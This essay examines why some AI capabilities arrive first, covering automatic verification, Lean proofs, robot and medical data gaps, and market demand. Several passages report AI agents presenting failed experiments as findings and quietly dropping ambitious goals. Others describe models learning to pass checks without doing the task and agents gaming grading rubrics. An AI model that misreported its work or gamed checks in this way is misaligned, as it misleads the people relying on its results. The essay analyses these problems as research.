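AI has since moved far beyond olympiad mathematics. Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists mostly of questions by professors and postdoctoral researchers. Each contributor condensed a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. The technology writer henry (2026), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, reports that the best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored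 97.6% on a corrected version. It also solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, working with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. Versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. Nobody could have refereed the proof by reading it, but the Lean community checked it within a day.

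The proof is stronger evidence for the value of automatic checking than for AI's ability to learn without human data. Although the AI went beyond existing human work, it relied heavily on it. Alpöge guided Claude for months, and a number theorist Torres cites says the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The code also builds on Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that people had been writing in Lean for years.

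### The verifier's law

Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, turned the idea into a general rule. Wei, an AI researcher, starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and moments to check. His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify to the extent that it meets five conditions:

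- objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good;
- fast checking: a check takes a few seconds;
- checking at scale: many checks can run at once;
- low noise: the result of the check closely matches the real quality of the solution;
- graded reward: the check can rank solutions by how good they are.

As evidence, Jason Wei points out that nearly all the popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions, and that AI has solved most of these benchmarks. But he adds that a benchmark that failed the conditions would be unlikely to become popular. His sample therefore contains hardly any tasks that are difficult to check, so it can't show that AI does worse on them. Wissner-Gross's table of breakthroughs had a similar flaw, because it left out the datasets that didn't lead to a breakthrough.

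His better example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best. One of its tasks was to find the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of a given size. Every attempt gets an exact score, so the system can improve by tiny steps. What it learns doesn't have to apply to anything else, since the aim is to solve that one problem.

Easy checking doesn't guarantee quick progress, though. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 open problems from the collection associated with Paul Erdős and asked five AI systems to prove or disprove each one in Lean, which checks proofs about as reliably as any method can. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 and the other four systems settled none. These problems may be too hard for current models to have a useful success rate. The law covers only tasks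 that are "possible to solve", but that condition ignores whether a model can already solve them often enough to learn from, which matters most at the start of training.

The benchmark also gives a fairer picture of autonomous ability than announcements do. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that people announce successes but not failures, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. Announcements often leave out the cost and the amount of human help too.

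### A bug, a history and a hypothesis

The five conditions are easiest to judge on particular tasks:

| Condition | Fixing a bug | Writing a history | Proposing a biological hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | usually | for dates, less so for interpretation | yes, though it may stay unknown for years |
| Fast checking | seconds or minutes | hours or days | weeks to years |
| Checking at scale | thousands at once | limited by expert readers | limited by laboratories and patients |
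| Low noise | if the tests are thorough | low for facts, high for overall quality | a single experiment can mislead |
| Graded reward | share of tests passed | rough marks | strength of the evidence |

Bug fixing meets every condition well if someone has written good tests. AI learned to fix bugs before it learned the other two tasks, as the law predicts.

A written history is hard to check automatically, partly because checking can take longer than writing, as Jason Wei notes about fact-checking essays. A faster fact-checker would help, but it wouldn't settle whether a book about the French Revolution gives too much weight to bread prices. Historians disagree about such questions after reading the same documents. Language models still write fluent history because they were trained on a great deal of it. Wei's verifier's law describes how well a model can learn from feedback, but a model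 can also learn by imitation when there are plenty of examples.

Biological hypotheses are hard to check mainly because testing them takes time. Wei's example is a diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a second but would take years to test. Faster experiments could reduce this problem, unlike the historian's. Researchers can also check predictions quickly against results they already have but keep hidden, as the CASP contests did for protein structures.

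Wei recommends preparing material such as an answer key to a set of competition problems, which makes checking an answer trivial. But an answer key is a form of recorded data, so checking and data are less separate than the verifier's law suggests. On this view, the Protein Data Bank is a very large answer key, and AlphaFold's success fits the verifier's law as well as it fits the theory that data determines which capabilities advance first. The two theories differ more clearly on problems nobody has solved yet. An answer key can't cover those, but Lean can check a new proof and the rules of chess can score a new game.

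### When a wrong answer passes

Even a check that is rarely wrong can let many bad solutions into the training data if the model solves few of the problems. In the earlier example, 98,000 of the 100,000 attempts were wrong. If the check wrongly accepts 1% of those, it lets through 980 bad solutions alongside the 2,000 good ones, and a third of the new training data is wrong. For a model that solves half of the problems, the same check would let through only 500 bad solutions alongside 50,000 good ones. Checks therefore need to be most accurate on the hardest tasks, where people are also most likely to miss a mistake.

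Training rewards anything that passes the check, so a model that stumbles on a way to pass without doing the task will learn to repeat it. In practice, this means the errors aren't random. FrontierMath has a mild form of this problem. A computer checks only the final answer, which a model can sometimes reach by numerical experiment without understanding why it is right. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved Tier 4 problem, said that earlier models had always tried numerical shortcuts, whereas GPT-6 Astra's solution was close to his own. The answer key also had faults. After OpenAI found more errors than expected, Epoch AI audited the benchmark, corrected 12 of Tier 4's 50 problems and removed seven.

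Lean is much harder to fool, but the people who checked the Riemann proof still took precautions. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists them. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, since a flawless proof of a slightly different theorem would have been worthless. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, then tested the proof. They used an exported copy that could not run any code, in case the original contained something designed to interfere with the checking.

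Few fields can take such care or have a check as strict as Lean. When no formal check exists, developers often ask another language model to judge the answer. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, calls Lean's test far more stringent than asking a language model whether an argument looks convincing. Training against such a judge may teach a model to give convincing answers rather than correct ones. This is a particular worry in alignment research, where some of the more reliable checks would be unsafe to run.

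### Beyond the best human examples

Automatic checking matters more as models approach the level of the best people. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can readily get from human experts or their existing work. Up to that level, developers improve the data by finding and recording existing skill. For example, OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, and the start-up Mechanize turns real software into practice tasks.

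There are no examples to record above the ceiling, so AI developers have to construct better data. One method is to let a model think for a long time about a problem, train it to give the resulting answer quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. Another is to set problems that are harder than any people have solved but whose answers are still easy to check. Forethought expects constructing data to be slower than collecting it, but doesn't expect this to stop AI from speeding up its own development, because the extra difficulty would be about the same at every later stage. Forethought also notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

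This reassurance is more convincing for mathematics than for history. In mathematics, the developer can check whether a longer attempt produced a valid proof, and so knows which new data is better than the old. Longer reflection may or may not improve a historian's book, and if no human judge is good enough to tell, the developer could train the next model on work that is no better than before.

### How far the skill carries over

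The limits of automatic checking would matter less if skills practised on checkable tasks carried over to everything else. The evidence is mixed. SWE-RL's model did get better at mathematics, but Forethought points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go, even though the same learning procedure can master both games. Mathematical skill doesn't fully carry over even to programming, a neighbouring field that is also easy to check. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The difference between these two very strong models is small and could reflect what each company chose to train for. Williams suggests that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

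Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a study they wrote with others, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

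The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six overall. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets and then presented the failures as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. A second system, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

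This is good evidence that a gap existed in the summer of 2026, but it covers only two papers. The graders also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers, although Kirgis and colleagues consider the papers too poor for this to have mattered. A single round of tests also can't show whether the gap is growing. METR found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, but the gap could still widen if they improve faster on easy-to-score ones.

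### Grading by rubric

The most obvious way to narrow the gap is to make open-ended work easier to check. A rubric replaces one vague judgement with a list of specific questions, which a person or another model can answer separately. For a history, the questions might be whether the dates are right, whether each quotation appears in its source and whether the author deals with the leading rival explanation. Cunningham (2025), in *LLM verification*, predicted that knowledge workers of all kinds would start attaching such checklists to their documents, with language models confirming that the facts are accurate, the logic is consistent and the central idea is new.

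ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. It consists of 134 long tasks, 19 of them professional work in fields such as finance and law, which the benchmark grades by rubric. Agents work for at least 12 hours, submit drafts, receive feedback and revise. Averaged over many tasks, their best score so far follows the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time to get halfway there, and β sets how sharply the score rises around that point. The same type of curve fits the office tasks and the formal proofs, so agents can evidently use feedback from a rubric to improve their work.

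Performance can differ between kinds of task that share a curve, because their S_max and t_mid can differ greatly. The agents also improved one piece of work during a single run, without any change to the underlying model, so these results don't show whether training on rubric scores produces a lasting skill. Agents can also game rubrics, so *EdgeBench* keeps its grading criteria on a separate system that the agent can't read.

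The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had feedback too, from AI reviewers that read their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later raised, and never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. Training against a check should help in cases like this, where the check is better than the work. But a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers. To find out whether AI reviewers are good enough to train on, someone would have to test whether they can recognise good papers as well as bad ones.

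## Why do some fields with plenty of data still lag?

AI is still poor at housework, despite the countless videos people have uploaded of cooking and folding laundry. It has also been slow to learn which treatment will help which patient, even though hospitals hold records on hundreds of millions of patients. These fields look like counterexamples to the idea that the supply of data decides which capabilities come first. The usual explanation is that their data lack something a model needs. This explanation is only useful if one can say what is missing and, ideally, show that adding it helps.

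### Robots need to know how the movement was made

Potter explains in *How to Train Your Robot* (2026) that a training example for a robot combines camera images and joint positions at one moment with the action that followed. The model learns to predict that action. A cooking video shows the scene but not the motor commands or forces that would reproduce the cook's movements.

Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and pictures used to train a large model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of recordings. YouTube has about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass. Simulators work well for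 robots that walk or fly, but they model friction and contact too crudely for robots that handle objects.

The estimate is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. The variety of the data also matters, not just the number of hours. Goldberg reports that machines made by Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data while sorting packages, but package sorting is a narrow task.

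Developers have traditionally collected robot data through teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot through a task. This is expensive, and the operator often can't feel the object, so developers have begun to record people instead. Generalist's *GEN-1*, announced in April 2026, learned from more than half a million hours (about 57 years) of human activity recorded with wearable devices. On Goldberg's scale, this shrinks the gap from 100,000-fold to less than 2,000-fold, although none of the pretraining data came from robots.

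After about one hour of robot data per task, Generalist's GEN-1 model succeeded 99% of the time on average at servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The company's previous model managed 64%, and a version of that model without pretraining managed 19%. The rise from 19% to 64% is good evidence that recordings of people help robots. The rise to 99% is harder to interpret, because the company improved its algorithms as well as adding data. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

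The Chinese company Xiaomi ran a cleaner experiment. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) describes a model pretrained on over 100,000 hours of people using handheld grippers, followed by further training that included 7,200 hours from robots. To measure the effect of pretraining data, the researchers used up to 20,000 hours of the gripper recordings and kept the model design and later training the same. They then tested robots on four tidying and packing tasks in unfamiliar rooms:

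| Gripper recordings in pretraining | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 53% |
| 20,000 hours | 75% |

The last doubling, from 10,000 to 20,000 hours, added six percentage points, so a lack of recorded movement was at least part of what held these robots back. It was probably not the only obstacle, since the full model set a record on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark with more than 42 varied tasks, with a success rate of just 13.9%.

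In November 2025, Generalist's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* declared that robotics was "no longer limited by data", based on a dataset of 270,000 hours. The company nearly doubled that dataset over the next five months.

### Self-driving cars and the events that rarely happen

Self-driving cars do record their own controls along with what their sensors detect. By February 2026, cars from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven nearly 200 million miles without a human driver (Waymo, 2026). But most of those miles were presumably uneventful, and an event that happens once in ten million miles would appear only about 20 times. That is few examples for today's learning methods, and each would involve different roads, weather and traffic. Waymo therefore also uses simulation, including a model that can generate scenes such as a tornado or an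 elephant in the road. This model is built on a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can draw on events that Waymo's cars have never encountered.

Waymo's driverless taxi service was open to the public in 14 cities by September 2026, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. The company says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But in November it recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in under six weeks, and in a separate fault they failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company then withdrew freeway trips nationwide.

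The theory that rare events are the problem fits closed lanes and police signals better than school buses, because buses stop at predictable times and anyone can stage a stop. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses. The company said it had finished installing a software fix in November 2025, but most of the violations the federal regulator is investigating came after that. Austin offered its buses and a parking lot for tests, and provided seven buses when Waymo brought two cars, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*.

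The regulator has not yet established the cause. In one case from January 2026, described by the US transport safety board (NTSB), the car stopped and asked a remote human assistant whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. More recordings of traffic would not have corrected the assistant's mistake. Six vehicles in all passed that bus, so a recording of the traffic there would also have contained several examples of incorrect driving.

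### Health records show one outcome per patient

Health records have more basic problems. Hospitals and insurers hold them separately, and privacy law restricts sharing. Staff enter many diagnosis codes for billing, so two hospitals may record the same illness differently. Methods such as federated learning, which drug companies used for protein structures, can improve access. Better standards can make the codes more consistent, but neither solution supplies the information that a model most needs to choose a treatment.

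For one patient, the effect of a drug is

effect = outcome with the drug − outcome without it

A patient either took the drug or didn't, so the record contains only one of these outcomes. Comparing different patients can be badly misleading, because doctors choose treatments for a reason. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate for everyone, but doctors give it mostly to the severely ill:

| | Deaths with the drug | Deaths without it |
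|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 800 (20%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |
| Mildly ill | 8 of 200 (4%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| All patients | 168 of 1,000 (17%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

In these invented figures, the drug helps both groups but appears harmful overall. A model that knows how ill each patient was can compare patients who were equally ill. But if doctors judged severity from how patients looked and never wrote it down, the records contain only the bottom row. With ten million more patients, the model would reach the same wrong answer with greater precision. A randomised trial avoids this by assigning the drug by chance, which is why a trial with a few thousand patients can be more informative than a whole country's records.

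A model trained on the records of pneumonia patients learned that asthma lowers the risk of dying. Hospitals had treated asthmatic patients as high-risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, so they did well. The records accurately reflected outcomes under existing care, but using them to decide who could safely go home would have been dangerous.

### Cells that nobody has disturbed

Biologists face a similar problem with cells. A gene-expression profile measures how active each gene is in a cell. Developers have trained large general-purpose networks, called foundation models, on tens of millions of these profiles, partly hoping to predict what happens when someone raises or lowers a gene's activity. Good predictions would make many experiments unnecessary.

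Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models and two other deep networks. One test used an experiment in which biologists had boosted 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models trained on all the single changes and half of the pairs, and then had to predict the results for the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits and compared the models with a simple sum:

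prediction = y_A + y_B − y_0

Here y_A and y_B are the average profiles after boosting gene A or gene B alone, and y_0 is the profile of untreated cells, all on a logarithmic scale. If another gene's activity is 5 in untreated cells, 7 after boosting A and 6 after boosting B, the formula predicts 8 after boosting both. It assumes that the two changes never interact, and it uses no data on pairs. Every model had a substantially larger error than this formula. The models were also no better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicts no change.

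In another test, the models had to predict the effect of changing a gene when the training data had no examples of changing it. None consistently beat a simple linear model, or even using the average result of all the changes in the training set as the prediction.

The researchers then varied the data behind the linear model. Adding what the foundation models had learned from ordinary profiles helped only slightly. Adding results from experiments that disturbed genes in another type of cell made the model consistently better than every other method tested. Ordinary profiles can show that two genes are active together, but this may be because one controls the other or because a third controls both. Experiments that disturb one gene help distinguish between these possibilities.

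This is good evidence that the foundation models had the wrong data, but the data isn't the whole explanation. The deep networks also trained on the results of gene-changing experiments and still did worse than simpler methods, so their design or training may also be part of the problem. The tests covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells.

Later results are mostly similar. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as established methods on ten datasets. *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) describes a linear model that predicts effects in new cell lines better than existing methods that use no outside biological knowledge. A variant can adapt to a new cell line after as few as ten measured gene changes. In *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (2026), the models that were best at sorting undisturbed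 cells were not necessarily best at predicting changes, and no model was best on every dataset and measure. However, some recent benchmarks use measures on which foundation models do better, and the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out".

### What scientific papers leave out

Training on published papers exposes a model to many conclusions but very few of the decisions that led to them. A chemist, for example, might try a reaction under 50 combinations of temperature and solvent and publish only the one that worked best. The other 49 results would show where the reaction stops working, but they stay in her notebook. Her reasons for abandoning an approach after two days stay there too, if she writes them down at all.

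In *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, Von Werra blames AI's weakness in science on this missing process data. He suggests that structured experiment logs and tools that record the messy intermediate steps of research could fill the gap, and he doubts that synthetic data can easily do the same. His explanation is plausible, but he doesn't compare models trained with and without such records. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested presented failed experiments as findings. They may have learned to do this from published papers, or from training that rewards work that looks finished.

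Some robot developers already save records of failure. The Chinese company AgiBot's 2026 dataset keeps and labels the moments when a robot makes an error and recovers, according to The Robot Report.

### Five questions to ask of a dataset

These cases suggest a short checklist:

- Does each input come with the right output, such as a camera image with the movement that followed?
- Do the records contain real information about the target?
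- Do they cover the rare cases that matter?
- Can developers get at the data, both legally and technically?
- Do the records show how people did the work, including what failed?

The easiest question to overlook is whether the data contain enough information to learn the target, because even a huge, accurate dataset may not. If two states of the world would produce the same records, no quantity of those records can show which is true. For example, a drug that helps and one that harms can look identical when nobody recorded how ill the patients were. More data of the same kind does improve coverage of rare cases, though slowly.

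Training data can be useful without fully meeting these conditions. GEN-1's pretraining data recorded human movements rather than a robot's, so strictly speaking it did not contain the outputs the model had to produce. For several simple tasks, an hour of robot data per task was enough to compensate.

### How to keep the theory testable

The checklist could also make the theory impossible to refute. If a field with abundant data lags, a defender can always find something the data lacks, since no dataset is perfect. If the field then advances without new data, the defender can say the old data was adequate. Most of the diagnoses above came after people knew which fields were lagging. The experiments on robots and cells are stronger evidence because researchers changed the data and measured what happened.

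A fair test of the theory's predictions about order would have to fix several things in advance:

- the tasks, and the score that counts as success;
- a rating of the data for each task, by people who don't know how well current models do;
- the methods and computing power that developers may use;
- a rival explanation, with its own prediction;
- the result that would count against the theory.

For example, researchers could choose 20 household tasks, rate the available recordings for each, and predict that robots will reach 90% success first on the tasks with the best ratings. Engineers could separately rank the same tasks by mechanical difficulty. If the engineers' ranking better predicted the order in which robots reached 90%, that would count against the theory. Because the researchers would have set the data ratings before seeing the results, they could not revise them afterward to make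 the theory fit.

Researchers already do parts of what is needed to test the order in which whole fields advance. *Pre-Registered External Evaluation Yields a Consistent Partial-Replication Category* (2026) tested three gene-expression models under a plan registered beforehand. Generalist fits curves to forecast how much more data a robot will need to reach a given level of performance, and these forecasts can turn out to be wrong. But they cover only one company's model and the tasks it chose, and a full test would need forecasts for many fields at once.

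## Is it data or demand that sets the order?

Mechanical difficulty, rather than data availability, might explain the order in which robots learn household tasks. For AI as a whole, the strongest rival explanation is market demand. People pay to create training data where they expect a return, so a capability may arrive early because customer demand led them to create the data for it.

Market demand differs from social value, which includes benefits to people who cannot pay. A program that recognised crop diseases for poor farmers might have great social value but hardly any market. By-product data, such as the parliamentary recordings that helped train speech recognisers, do not depend directly on either.

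### How demand and data can rise together

Several causal paths can produce a link between data and capability:

- market demand → purchased data → capability
- market demand → researchers, computing power and testing → capability
- unrelated human activity → by-product data → capability
- wealth → both market demand and by-product data
- capability → new demand and new data

English speakers have more money to spend than speakers of most languages, so companies have good reason to improve English speech recognition. English speakers also produce far more subtitled broadcasts and audiobooks. English would therefore have low error rates whether data or demand mattered more.

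If companies buy whatever data a profitable product needs, demand sets the order in which capabilities advance, even though models can't be trained without the data. But data from activities unrelated to the product can lead to earlier progress on a capability that nobody was paying for. To distinguish the two effects, researchers need cases where the supply of data changed while demand stayed the same, or the reverse.

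### What AI companies pay for

Mercor, an American company that began as a recruiting service, pays lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to produce training data and judge models' answers. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays figures from The Information. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, and Mercor pays roughly two thirds of its revenue to the experts. In November it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025.

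AI companies also buy training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise tasks and be scored automatically. *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor bought Deeptune, a maker of these environments, in July. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate does not give a separate figure for training environments.

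These sums are small compared with the cost of computing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 16 times what Mercor earned from all its customers in half a year. The largest developers could evidently afford more data than they buy, so what they buy probably depends mainly on the return they expect.

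虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now calculate what a dataset earns them, compare models trained with and without it, and blacklist suppliers whose data turn out to be messy. A record of a user's actions sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a piece of work sells for around 10,000 yuan. A friend at the AI developer DeepSeek suggested that the founder of a profitable app company sell the company's data instead of making products. Once by-product data have a price, companies have a reason to produce more, and such data become harder to distinguish from purchased data.

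Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, writes of his customers in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026), "Labs want models that do economically valuable work." But AI companies don't simply cover the largest industries first. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts the occupations in which at least one task has five or more test questions in an index of 29 public benchmarks. It finds 29 of 36 in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education.

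Healthcare is an enormous market, so demand alone can't explain that gap. Much of the work is physical, and its results are slow to check. The map is also only indirect evidence about training data. It leaves out private tests, tests that models have largely solved, and tests that don't require a model to act as an agent. Mercor also profits from filling the gaps the map shows.

### A $30 million dataset

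Suppose a model needs 100,000 expert examples to learn a skill, each example takes two hours, and experts charge $150 an hour. The dataset then costs

100,000 × 2 × $150 = $30 million

Suppose a skill requires 100,000 training examples at $300 each, a price within the range that 虎嗅网 reports. The dataset would cost $30 million. A firm that expects the skill to bring in $1 billion will buy the data, even if it gives the project only a one-in-ten chance of working. Suppose a second skill needs a dataset at the same price and would be worth $500 million to the public, but would earn its developer only $5 million because most of the people who benefit can't pay. No firm will buy that dataset. The two skills have identical data requirements, so demand alone decides which comes first.

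By-product data can change that decision. If public clinics already hold 90,000 suitable examples and can share them, a firm has to buy only the other 10,000:

| Skill | Expected revenue | Cost of the missing data | Worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | $1 billion | $30 million | yes |
| Public benefit, no existing records | $5 million | $30 million | no |
| Public benefit, 90,000 existing records | $5 million | $3 million | yes |

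The same 90,000 records would save the developer of the commercial skill $27 million and perhaps some months of work, but the developer would have gone ahead without them. By-product data therefore make the most difference where expected revenue is low compared with the cost of the data. A learning method that needed a tenth as many examples would have the same effect as the clinics' records. The calculation leaves out engineering and computing costs, which would rule out some more low-revenue projects.

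### Data that no AI company would have bought

Protein structures are an extreme case. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) puts the cost of determining one structure by experiment at around $100,000 to $300,000. At the lower figure, the roughly 140,000 structures that existed when DeepMind collected AlphaFold 2's training data would have cost $14 billion, though repeat structures of a familiar protein may be cheaper. It is hard to imagine any company paying that in 2018 to train a model. Biologists had already paid for the structures, mostly with public money, because they wanted to learn about particular proteins, and that demand shaped the archive.

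Researchers have also made datasets for their own use. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, came out of a 2008 summer school run by a Canadian research institute. *How small is big enough?* (Souza, Geuna and Rodríguez, 2025) reports that graduate students did most of the labelling. The set was small enough for a personal computer, so researchers could use it to test new network designs, including AlexNet, before training on larger collections. Among 28,393 papers that used open labelled datasets, those using CIFAR-10 had more citations in later patents. These citations show that the dataset was influential, but computer vision might have advanced just as quickly without it, because researchers might have adopted another small set of pictures.

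### Rich languages and large languages

Languages offer a way to compare market demand with social value, because some languages with many speakers have little economic weight. *Systematic Inequalities in Language Technology Performance across the World's Languages* (Blasi, Anastasopoulos and Neubig, 2022) counted the papers that mention each language in an archive of more than 60,000 papers on language technology. The approximate GDP of a language's speakers predicted this count with substantially less error than the number of speakers did.

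This suggests that research on a language tracks the size of its economy more closely than its number of speakers. But the two are strongly correlated, since a language's GDP is roughly its number of speakers multiplied by their average income. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how well systems perform, because companies build many systems without publishing and a much-studied language can still have bad ones. Rich countries have more universities, digital text and customers, so the result can't show whether researchers, by-product data or demand produced the papers.

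Blasi and colleagues also measured how well a technology serves the world as a whole:

M = Σ d_l · u_l

Here u_l is the quality of the technology in language l, as a share of the best possible, and d_l is the weight given to that language. The weights add up to one and are proportional to n_l^τ, where n_l is the number of speakers. With τ = 1 every speaker counts equally, and with τ = 0 every language does. If there were only two languages, with 90 million and 10 million speakers, a translation system that worked perfectly for the larger one and not at all for the smaller would score 0.9 with τ = 1 and 0.5 with τ = 0. Counting every speaker equally favours more work on Mandarin and Hindi, while a value of τ in between favours languages such as Amharic, Bengali and Yoruba. Anyone who says that AI has advanced in the wrong order for society therefore has to specify whose benefit counts and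 how much.

Two of the six technologies studied spread well beyond rich languages. Synthetic speech existed for more than 630 languages because one project used recordings of people reading the New Testament aloud, although in most of them the quality was only about half that of the best English system. Systems that inflect words, such as turning "run" into "runs", covered about 140 languages and mostly worked well. Linguists around the world had contributed small, carefully checked datasets for them in return for academic credit. In both cases, people supplied the data for reasons other than sales.

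### The same kind of contract with more cameras

The best study of data's separate effect comes from China's facial recognition industry. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, examined 919 firms whose first government contract came from a police force or another public security agency. A firm that analyses police video can use the footage, or an algorithm trained on it, to develop other products. The researchers called a contract data-rich if the agency's area had more high-resolution surveillance cameras per resident than the median, and data-scarce otherwise. They then compared the growth in the two groups' commercial software, such as programs that recognise shoppers:

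effect of extra data = growth after a data-rich contract − growth after a data-scarce one

After allowing for general trends, firms with data-scarce contracts released about 5.8 more commercial products over three years than before, while firms with data-rich contracts released about 7.7 more. The difference is 1.9 products, or 20.2% of the earlier level (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.9). Among firms with data-rich contracts, software for government customers rose by 2.9 products, or 51.9%, relative to the firms with less data.

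Any police contract brings a firm money and prestige, so comparing one contract with another removes much, but not all, of their influence. Firms that won data-rich contracts were older, better funded and already more productive, but the two groups' output had not been diverging before the contracts. The result held when Beraja and colleagues controlled for firms' earlier output and funding, contract size, the tasks required and local income, and when they excluded Beijing and Shanghai. It even appeared among firms whose parent company already had a government contract, where a new contract should have added little to their reputation.

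The study counts registered software products but doesn't measure how accurately they recognise faces or how well they sell. Another model sorted the products by type of customer, with a median accuracy of only 72%. The number of cameras also indicates only how much footage a firm could have received.

State demand for surveillance helped to create this data. *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues, found that local unrest led governments to buy more facial recognition, so the extra government software could partly reflect police demand. Demand explains the commercial software less well, because nobody installed street cameras to help shops recognise their customers. For commercial software, the footage was by-product data, and it increased output without any known change in what shops would pay.

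### Do scientists go where the data are?

If data attract AI use in science, AI papers should cluster on well-documented topics. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in 2026, tested this on 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences. A language model identified 310,957 papers that used AI. A second model turned each paper's title and abstract into a point in space, placing similar papers close together. The researchers measured the breadth of a sample of papers as

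breadth = max ‖p_i − c‖

where p_i is the position of paper i and c is the average position of the sample. The breadth is thus the distance from the centre to the most distant paper. It was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. A single eccentric paper can determine this number, but a measure of how evenly the papers were spread also showed AI papers clustering more.

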